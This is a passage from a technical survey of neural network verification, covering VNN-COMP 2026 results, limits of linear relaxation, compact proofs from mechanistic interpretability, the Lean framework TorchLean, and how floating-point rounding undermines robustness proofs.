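| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and all 245 instances in the extended track. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI system.

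ACAS Xu gives an idea of the progress since 2017. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each. Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another.

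The extended track also bears on the argument about languages. Four of its benchmarks, with 200 instances in total, were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which appeared the same year. α,β-CROWN solved all 200, proving 80 and finding counterexamples for the other 120. At least on these problems, the solvers could handle the new language within months.

Most of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve involved images. Five groups account for 190 of them: 77 concerned vision transformers, 40 came from CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), 28 from a set of small classifiers with very short time limits, 23 from TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and 22 from Kaulen's benchmark. The best result on Kaulen's benchmark was 38 of 60, but he had deliberately included 18 instances that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds.

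SuperSimple, the minimal verifier that never splits a problem into cases, proves properties using linear relaxation with tuned slopes. It solved 46% of the regular track's instances on a machine with no graphics processor. More than half of the instances it solved (823) were from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So a simple search is often enough to find a fault, and most of the additional techniques in the leading tools are for proving that no fault exists.

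On the malware-detection benchmark malbeware, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This was nearly inevitable, because the benchmark designers had removed every instance that basic linear relaxation could prove. α,β-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 is therefore its share of the hard cases, not of all the images in the dataset.

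Other features of the competition also make its percentages hard to carry over to practice. Tool developers choose their own settings, and many also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, although these include the two on which its tool left the most instances unsolved. Some designers also simplified their networks until a verifier could handle them. The vision transformers use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual, and the object detector has a much smaller core than the published model it is based on. A database index originally used a switch to choose between several networks, but it became a single larger network because verifiers could not easily handle the switch. Results on the original versions would probably be worse.

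### Why the number of parameters is misleading

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, but only 123 of the 200 for the vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters. Other benchmarks show equally little connection between size and difficulty. The time limits in the table below are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Main non-linear operations | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
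|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | ReLU | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | softmax, products | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | sign function, max pooling | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | ReLU | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattices | up to 67 million | 2 | ReLU | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
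| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | ReLU, max pooling | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of inputs that can vary matters because a verifier can quickly split up a two-dimensional region, however large the network is. This is why the lattice networks are easy. VGGNet-16 has about 150,000 inputs, but its queries change anywhere from one pixel to all of them, so some involve very few dimensions.

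The size of the allowed change matters too. A neuron needs an approximation only if its input can be both positive and negative, and few neurons meet that condition when the allowed change is very small. As the allowed change grows, more neurons need approximating and each approximation becomes looser.

Much of the difficulty with transformers probably comes from the operations they use. A ReLU has a single corner, so one split makes it exactly linear on each side. A transformer's attention layer passes its scores through softmax, which involves exponentials and a division, and then multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. These functions are curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes them linear. In the traffic-sign networks, the problem is instead the sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1. No tool proved any of these networks' 45 properties, and the only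 instances solved were those where a tool found a counterexample.

Only two tools solved all 80 instances for the tiny drone controller. PyRAT, which ranked third overall, solved 8 and NNV solved 9. The properties cover rings around a target state instead of a small neighbourhood of one input, so verifying them requires fairly tight bounds.

The vision transformer result also needs some qualification. The models have only two or three layers, and each query was limited to 100 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for VGGNet-16. The benchmark's designers had removed queries that simple bounds could prove and queries for which an attack found a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining queries, but the benchmark cannot be used to check these claims because it has almost no known counterexamples.

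### What relaxations cannot do

The NP-hardness results described earlier concern running time, while other results address what a relaxation can prove in a single pass, without splitting, however fast the computer is.

The universal approximation theorem shows that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes a newer version for interval analysis, in which some network approximates the function and also has nearly exact interval bounds. So if interval analysis fails on one network, there is a similar network on which it would succeed. But the textbook adds that the known construction probably needs a network of exponential size.

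*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, by Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev (2021), proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This does not contradict the positive theorem, which finds a suitable network for a given function and tolerance, whereas here the network is given first and the specification is chosen afterwards.

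Linear relaxation is more precise, but it has limits of its own. A network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b as b + ReLU(a − b). If both lie between 0 and 1, so does the answer. The input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line gives

b + ReLU(a − b) ≤ b + 0.5(a − b) + 0.5 = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5,

which reaches 1.5 when a = b = 1. Splitting on the neuron fixes this, since the output is then simply a in one case and b in the other.

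Rearranging the network does not help in general. In 2024 Baader, Mark Niklas Müller, Yuhao Mao and Vechev showed in *Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxations* that relaxations more precise than intervals can give exact bounds for a wider class of functions of one variable. But for some simple functions of several variables, like this maximum, no ReLU network that computes the function makes even the best relaxation that treats neurons one at a time exact on every range of inputs.

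These theorems do not cover branch and bound or cutting planes, which gives verifier builders a reason to use those methods, but splitting brings back the exponential number of cases.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

α,β-CROWN knows a network's layout and weights, but not how the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out the algorithm that training had produced. This reverse engineering of trained networks is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

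"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The goal was to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness near one input. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try every one. This brute-force proof took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average.

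The networks' attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that they needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the network is correct on the sequence 5, 60, 12, 30 if it is correct on the sequences that combine 60 and 30 with copies of 5 and on those that combine them with copies of 12. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.31%.

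Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A proof with about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70.2%, but only 34.9% without a trick for bounding sums more tightly. Some proofs using cruder approximations guaranteed almost nothing. Across the 102 strategies the team tried, a more faithful account of the network tended to give a better guarantee for the same length of proof.

The main obstacle, as with relaxation, is that a proof has to allow for the worst way in which small errors could combine. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is close to a very simple matrix plus a small error. These errors look like noise and do little harm in practice, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest giving up worst-case proof at this point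 and accepting arguments about typical behaviour, which would be a weaker guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work in the same line by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. This is a more modest use than verifying large models. The original experiments also left out feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which are standard parts of language models.

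### The distance to language models

In safeNLP, the text benchmark in VNN-COMP, an existing model first turns each sentence into a vector. The query concerns only a classifier with one hidden layer that reads 30 numbers, so the proof does not cover the language model that produces the vector.

The nearest attempts on a real language model concern GPT-2, a 2019 model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the 124-million-parameter version predicts the same next token after small changes to the input's numerical representation. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It depends on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong in tests, so the factor was raised to 2, and no errors appeared. This is useful evidence of stability, but weaker than the proofs α,β-CROWN is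 designed to produce.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used sound bounds on GPT-2, but only one layer at a time, and the property they studied concerned an interpretation of the model rather than its answers. Researchers often explain a layer using a simpler stand-in network. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far the stand-in could differ from the layer when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%.

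They could not chain these results into a proof about all of GPT-2, because passing a set of inputs through many layers tends to make the bounds too loose to be useful. They propose verifying each block of layers on its own box of inputs, then showing that the block's outputs fit inside the box for the next. So far the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. They think tighter analysis and retraining could close the gap, but have not yet done it. The largest current language models with published sizes have thousands of times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

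More solving power would not be enough. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. The robustness property is false for those sentences, so a faster verifier would only find the counterexamples sooner. Not every such change is a mistake, because a sentence can often continue in more than one reasonable way.

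## The view that networks should be defined inside a proof assistant

Verifiers work on an exported copy of the network, so a mistake in the translation can produce a valid proof about a different network from the one people run. Some researchers want to avoid the translation by defining the network inside a proof assistant, so that people can run it, train it and prove theorems about it in one language. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) attempt this in the proof assistant Lean with *TorchLean*, which resembles the single-language roadmap of Cordeiro and colleagues.

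Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. People usually build proofs with *tactics*, commands that automate part of the work. A faulty tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

### A failed proof that finds a bug

The idea is older than TorchLean. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used an early version of Lean to build Certigrad, a system for training networks. They wanted proofs because bugs in training code are hard to notice. When a network learns badly, people tend to blame noisy data or poor settings, though the cause may be a wrong gradient.

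Their introductory example is the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove that this is correct for every x. A tactic applies the rules of calculus and leaves the programmer with

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is true only at x = 0. The proof cannot go through, and the right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have written.

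Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that make random choices as they run. It states that the gradient computed from a random sample is *unbiased*, meaning its average over all samples is the true gradient of the average loss. Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate its data, on the MNIST digits. The autoencoder performed about as well as the same model in TensorFlow.

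This guarantee depended on standard facts of calculus that Selsam and colleagues took as axioms, and a single false axiom could in principle allow Lean to prove anything. It also depended on Eigen, a fast C++ library that did the matrix arithmetic and that they had to assume was correct. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, now supplies the calculus, so TorchLean does not need to assume it, but the dependence on unverified fast libraries remains.

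### Shapes in the types

A *tensor* is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a table or a stack of images. PyTorch checks tensor shapes only while a program runs, but TorchLean makes the shape part of the tensor's type, so Lean checks it beforehand. In TorchLean, a tensor is either a single number or a function that takes a position from 0 to n − 1 and returns a tensor with one fewer dimension. For example, a table with two rows and three columns is a function that takes one of two row positions and returns that row, which is itself a function that takes one of three column positions and returns a number.

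Suppose a classifier gives c scores to each of n images, and its last step adds a bias for each class. In slightly simplified Lean, that step is

```
def addBias {α : Type} [Add α] {n c : Nat}
    (X : Fin n → Fin c → α) (b : Fin c → α) :
    Fin n → Fin c → α :=
  fun i j => X i j + b j
```

`Fin n` is the type of positions below n, and `α` is the type of number the network uses. If the programmer writes `b i` instead of `b j`, Lean rejects the definition, because `i` is a position among the images and `b` takes a position among the classes.

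PyTorch can accept the same mistake. With three images and three classes, a bias laid out as a column has a compatible shape, so PyTorch adds the first bias to every score of the first image, the second to every score of the second, and so on. Adding the same number to all of an image's scores never changes which is highest, so the network would run normally but ignore its biases when choosing a class. But Lean catches the mistake only because n and c are separate variables. If the programmer had fixed both at 3, `b i` and `b j` would have the same type and Lean would accept either.

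Many mistakes do not affect the shape. In a language model, an attention layer lets each position in a text draw on other positions, and a *mask* determines which ones. Position i must not draw on later positions, because they contain the words the model is learning to predict. The mask should therefore allow position j only if j ≤ i. If a programmer writes j ≤ i + 1 instead, the mask is still an n-by-n table of true-or-false values, so the type checker accepts it.

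For example, if three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 6 and attention averages the ones it can use, the correct output at position 2 is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. With the wrong mask it is 3, because the average includes the 6. To rule out the mistake, somebody has to state and prove a further theorem that changing later positions never changes the output at an earlier one. That theorem is false for the wrong mask, since changing the 6 to 0 lowers the output at position 2 from 3 to 1.

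Padding has the same problem. A 3-by-3 convolution can keep a 28-by-28 image the same size by surrounding it with zeros or by repeating the pixels at its edges, and the output has the same type either way. George and colleagues include a collection of such faults with TorchLean, each with a property that would expose it, though somebody still has to think of the property.

### Types that constrain behaviour

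Refinement types can express some of these properties. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) introduces them through the perceptron, a network with a single neuron, using the language F\* and the SMT solver Z3.

For example, a perceptron that returns 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, and 0 otherwise, acts as a logical "and" for inputs of 0 and 1. A programmer who also wants it to tolerate slightly low inputs could give it the type

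(x₁ : ℝ {x₁ ≥ 0.9}) → (x₂ : ℝ {x₂ ≥ 0.9}) → (y : ℝ {y = 1}).

To check the type, the solver looks for two inputs of at least 0.9 that make x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 zero or negative. Two such inputs always add up to at least 1.8, so the solver finds no counterexample and the program passes. If training had produced a bias of −1.9 instead of −1.5, the inputs 0.9 and 0.9 would be a counterexample and the compiler would reject the program.

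With refinement types, the programmer writes no proof, which is a considerable advantage over Lean. But the type checker can verify only what its solver can decide, and Z3 failed on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Wen Kokke and colleagues explored refinement types for networks further in 2020, again with SMT solvers. TorchLean uses types for shapes and states behaviour in separate theorems, which people can prove by hand or with computed bounds.

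### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations. Each node has an index, an operation, a list of the nodes that supply its inputs, and an output shape. A node can take inputs only from nodes with lower indices, so the graph has no loops and evaluation always finishes. A network that repeats a step, such as a recurrent network, needs a fixed number of repetitions written out in advance. The graph does not specify what kind of numbers the network computes with.

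The two-neuron network from earlier, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), forms a graph with four nodes. Evaluating it with different kinds of number gives the following results.

| Node | Real number, x = 0.1 | 32-bit float, x = 0.1 | Interval, x from −1 to 1 | Linear upper bound, same range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 0.10000000149… | [−1, 1] | x |
| Multiply by 1 and −1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.10000000149…, −0.10000000149… | [−1, 1], [−1, 1] | x, −x |
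| ReLU | 0.1, 0 | 0.10000000149…, 0 | [0, 1], [0, 1] | 0.5x + 0.5, −0.5x + 0.5 |
| Add | 0.1 | 0.10000000149… | [0, 2] | 1 |

Usually, PyTorch would compute the float column, and a verifier would compute the last two columns from its own reading of an exported file. In TorchLean, all four columns come from the same graph. For a supported set of operations, George and colleagues prove that the intervals always contain the exact values. The proof goes through the nodes in order, showing that if the intervals for a node's inputs are correct, so is the interval for its output.

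TorchLean still relies on one translation, which turns users' PyTorch-style programs into graphs. For a restricted class of simple forward programs, George and colleagues prove that the graph gives the same result as the program on every input, including the same error if the program fails. They leave the general case to future work.

They also do not try to match the best verifiers at finding bounds. An outside verifier can find the bounds and pass a certificate to Lean. To prove y ≤ 1.5 for the two-neuron network, the certificate would list an input range of −1 to 1 for each ReLU, the two linear upper bounds in the table, and the final bound of 1. Lean recomputes each entry from the graph and checks that 1 is at most 1.5.

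A certificate may also mark a neuron as always active or always inactive. If a faulty verifier marked both neurons as always inactive, it could "prove" that y is always 0. Lean would reject this certificate, because a neuron is always inactive only if the upper end of its input range is at most 0, and here that upper end is 1.

The same test makes it hard to check the full method of α,β-CROWN, because the method splits on neurons, marking them as active or inactive even when their ranges include both signs. TorchLean's format for split proofs divides the input region instead, and this cannot exactly reproduce a split on a neuron deep in the network.

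### Backpropagation as a theorem

Training depends on gradients, and so do some proofs, for instance about how quickly a controller approaches its target. Frameworks compute gradients by *reverse-mode differentiation*, also known as backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph from the output. People trust it because it has survived heavy use. George and colleagues prove it correct, in the form

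backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ s.

⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph G computes, and D⟦G⟧(x) is its Jacobian at x, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The superscript T swaps the matrix's rows and columns. The vector s contains a weight for each output. A loss has only one output, so s is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

In the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, the first neuron is active and the second is not. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and passes 1 back to each neuron. The active ReLU leaves this value unchanged and the inactive one replaces it with 0. The input feeds the first neuron with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so the gradient at the input is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1. This is correct because the output equals x near 0.5.

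The theorem applies to any well-typed graph without loops, provided the arithmetic is over the real numbers and each operation comes with a proof that its derivative rule is correct. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a graph containing ReLUs needs a weaker version of the theorem, which holds only at inputs where no ReLU receives 0.

The first stage of the proof shows that sending a small change d forwards through the graph and weighting the result by s gives the same number as sending s backwards and multiplying by d. The second uses calculus to show that these forward and backward calculations are derivatives. George and colleagues say the first stage works for any kind of number with the right operations, including floats. That cannot be literally true of floats, because for a single weight w it requires (w × d) × s = d × (w × s), and rounding can make the two sides differ.

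TorchLean has derivative proofs for many operations, including convolution, softmax, layer normalisation and attention without a mask. It has none for pooling, a standard way of shrinking images inside a network, or for the masked blocks that make up a GPT-style language model. TorchLean can train a small GPT-style model, but the theorem does not yet cover the whole model.

### Small experiments

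George and colleagues ran TorchLean on many kinds of model, including image classifiers, diffusion models and GPT-style models, mainly to show that it can express them. Their verification experiments are much smaller.

The simplest is a classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits, with 64 inputs, ten outputs, no hidden layer and 650 parameters. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. Lean's checker certified that 318 predictions would stay the same if every input changed by up to 0.02, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per image. With no hidden layer, a short formula gives the exact answer for each image, so this example tests whether the checking procedure works more than how hard a problem it can handle.

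A harder test used 30 robustness queries about MNIST networks in the style of VNN-COMP.

| Where the bounds came from | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | linear relaxation | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | linear relaxation with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Outside program on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Outside program on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

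α-CROWN is the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes the slopes, without splitting into cases. Importing its slopes saved time in Lean but proved nothing more, and George and colleagues think that better bounds on the middle layers, or splitting, would be necessary. The 13 results from outside programs would count as TorchLean results only after Lean had checked certificates for them.

George and colleagues call a result "proved" if it is a theorem that Lean's kernel accepts, and "checked" if it is an answer from a checking program written in Lean. Even the six results from Lean are only checked. The program used ordinary 64-bit floats for speed, and Lean's kernel cannot reason about those, so the results also depend on the machine's arithmetic.

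Another experiment, on a neural controller of width 100, showed how slow more exact arithmetic can be. One stage of training searches for states in which the controller might fail to approach its target. PyTorch completed a small run of this stage in about 0.015 seconds. TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long, because it used a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. TorchLean then computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the training loss over a small box of states. This bound applies only to that box and does not prove that the controller is stable.

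### What users still have to trust

| Outside Lean's proofs | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| GPU routines | each returns the result that its Lean definition specifies |
| The processor's 32-bit arithmetic | it matches TorchLean's bit-level model |
| The Python program that converts ONNX and VNN-LIB files | it preserves the network and the property |
| Arb and FLINT, libraries for high-precision arithmetic | their bounds on functions such as tanh are correct |
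| Lean's compiler and runtime | they run the checking programs as written |

The GPU routines matter most because they do nearly all the arithmetic in any large model. They are written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, and Lean calls them through a *foreign function interface*, a mechanism for running code from another language. In Lean, each routine has a name and a type but no definition. TorchLean can check that two matrices have compatible shapes before passing them on, but a routine that always returned zeros would have the same type as a correct one.

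George and colleagues address this by stating the assumption explicitly. Lean proves theorems about the graph, and a theorem about the running system also needs the premise that the routines agree with the graph, which the team tests but does not prove. The project has since changed its fast code, but the problem remains. Its software page, LeanDojo's *TorchLean*, describes a GPU version that uses LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch, for tensor values and local gradients. According to the page, this code is outside the Lean proofs.

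Running the network on another device would require another translation. Somebody would have to write a small interpreter for TorchLean graphs on that device, or generate C or Rust code from the graphs, and then show that the result still matched the original graph.

Defining a network inside a proof assistant lets users see what they are relying on. LeanDojo's *External Tools and FFI* requires anything Lean has not checked to remain a named trust boundary. An ordinary toolchain from PyTorch to a verifier involves many of the same assumptions, but usually nobody writes them down.

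### Proofs about learning

Proof assistants can also handle a question that verifiers do not address, namely how often a network will be wrong on new examples. A *generalisation bound* limits that error rate using the errors on examples people already have. A simple one applies to a network tested on n fresh examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If a network gets 2% of 10,000 test images wrong and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 1.5%, so the true error is at most about 3.5% with 99% confidence. This bound applies to the average over images like those in the test. Unlike a robustness proof, it does not rule out failure on any particular image.

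Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved generalisation bounds in the proof assistant Coq in *Certifying the True Error* (2019). *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) is more modest and covers only classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) brought a standard part of the theory into Lean. These bounds are general mathematics, so they can be checked once in Lean or Coq and then applied to many models.

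Calculating a useful bound for a particular model is a separate task. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) does this outside a proof assistant, with methods closer to those of a verifier, and reports bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound calculations. Its largest examples are classification heads, which are small final layers trained on top of large language models.

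Among work on proving properties of an individual network, the closest to TorchLean is by Achim Brucker and Amy Stell. In 2023 they described tools for importing trained networks into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proving safety or correctness properties there. People can keep training in their usual framework, but the proof then depends on the import being faithful.

### Would anyone use it?

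Most people who train networks use Python, and few are likely to move to a system that is slower and has fewer operations. George and colleagues do not expect them to, and suggest training large models elsewhere and importing the structure and weights into Lean for checking. This is sensible, but it brings back a translation between the trained model and the verified one, and avoiding that translation was the original reason for working inside a proof assistant.

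Speed creates similar pressure. One developer describes the problem in *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry. The first version kept everything in Lean except the matrix multiplications. It worked on networks up to ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, but ran slowly because every operation crossed the foreign function interface. The second version used Lean to generate code for JAX, a fast Python library. This improved performance, but the network no longer ran in Lean.

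These difficulties matter less for small networks in critical systems, where the system can run the verified part directly and an engineer may accept a long wait for a stronger guarantee. Another option is to leave the network outside the proof assistant and bring in only the theorem about it, as Vehicle does.

Formal proofs also take a lot of work. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020), an earlier project in Lean, reports about 2,500 lines for one development. Each new operation in TorchLean needs a definition, a rule for its shapes, a proof about its derivative, rules for its bounds and support for the different kinds of number. AI systems could plausibly write much of this, since Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. However, George and colleagues do not report how much labour TorchLean took or whether AI wrote any of its proofs, so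 the project does not show how much AI has reduced the work.

Even if proofs took less work to produce, people would still have to read the theorems. FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention on a GPU by dividing the work into tiles, and TorchLean has a theorem that its FlashAttention operator equals ordinary attention. In the simplified version that the paper prints, the operator is defined as ordinary attention, and the tile sizes are ignored. The whole proof is `rfl`, which works because the two sides are the same by definition. George and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not verify any GPU code, but someone who saw only its name could easily think it did.

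## The view that the proof must cover the code that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers only approximate that function. The processor in a car or an aircraft stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. Even TorchLean, which models this rounding, has to assume that the GPU code agrees with its model. Some researchers conclude that a proof about the real-valued network is about a function that nobody deploys, and that verification should start from the running computation instead.

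*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states this view most strongly. It argues that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the theoretical one, so a proof about the theoretical network does not establish how the deployed one behaves. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the rounding errors and on who chose the network's weights.

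### How rounding changes a sum

A single-precision floating-point number has 32 bits: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. This gives about seven decimal digits, and the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, the gap is 2, so the format has no way to store 2²⁴ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In single precision, therefore,

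(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0.

Double precision has 52 bits for the digits, and there the answer is 1.

The order of operations also matters, because floating-point addition is not *associative*. In single precision, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1. This happens with small numbers too. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron with a thousand inputs sums a thousand products, which can be added in a great many orders.

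Rounding can also break a property that follows from simple algebra. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers SoftSign never decreases, but a proof of this does not hold for code that runs in single precision. At x = 15 the code returns 0.9375. If x rises to about 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large, and the output falls to 0.93749994.

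### One model file, several computations

An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, and Cordeiro and colleagues list other ways the same file can lead to different results.

| Source of variation | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Parallel execution | the order in which processor cores or GPU threads combine their partial sums |
| Automatic choice of algorithm | a convolution may run as a plain loop, a matrix multiplication, a Fourier transform or Winograd's method, which needs fewer multiplications |
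| Layer fusion | the runtime may merge a convolution with the normalisation layer after it |
| Mathematical libraries | the last digits of functions such as the exponential |
| Low-level code | softmax routines may first shift all the scores by a constant, which changes nothing over the real numbers |

Some of these can vary between two runs on the same machine. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm but, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, ONNX Runtime does not.

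The same paper cites larger effects, including a 2.9% difference in accuracy when Pham and colleagues repeated a training run on different platforms. That result has little bearing on verification, because small differences can build up over thousands of training steps, whereas a verifier checks a network whose weights are fixed.

### False proofs in practice

The concern goes back to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, by Jia and Rinard (2020), who searched systematically for cases where the running network violated a robustness proof. They trained classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the complete verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it, so that a tiny rounding error might be enough to make the proof false. They then looked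 for a nearby image that the running network put in a different class.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. They found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that used Winograd's method accounted for 32 of the 82, although all five used the same weights. Jia and Rinard had moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 out of 320 does not estimate how often ordinary proofs are false.

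CROWN, an incomplete verifier and an early form of the linear relaxation in α,β-CROWN, did better in this test. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for images so close to the limit of robustness, which gave it a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs from CROWN too when they could choose the network's weights as well as its inputs.

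### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if every property it proves holds for the real-valued network. It is *practically sound* if every property it proves holds for the deployed network in its *environment*, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, an input has a set of possible outputs, and the property must hold for all of them.

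Careful verifiers already account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so that the exact value stays between them. This makes them theoretically sound, but the earlier sum shows why they may not be practically sound. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in single precision, and the verifier uses intervals.

| Order | Output of the running code | Interval computed in the same order |
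|---|---|---|
| (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) | 1 | [1, 1] |

In the first order, the verifier bounds 1 + 2²⁴ by the neighbouring floating-point numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2]. In the second order nothing needs rounding, so the interval is [1, 1]. If the verifier uses the second order and the running code uses the first, the code returns 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval even though the verifier has made no arithmetic error. Unlimited precision in the verifier would not help, because the exact answer is also 1.

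Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds from interval analysis always contain the exact real value, and that they also contain the deployed value if the analysis uses the deployed order of operations. When the order varies, the lower bound is safe if the analysis uses the order that gives the smallest output, and the upper bound is safe if it uses the order that gives the largest. They also prove that if the environment allows every order, then for some sums, interval analysis in one order misses an output that another order can produce. Zonotopes and linear relaxation have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they amount to interval analysis.

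Finding the worst order is difficult. Sorting the numbers by size does not always give it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. A verifier could manage without it, however, by using a standard result of numerical analysis. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, without overflow, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

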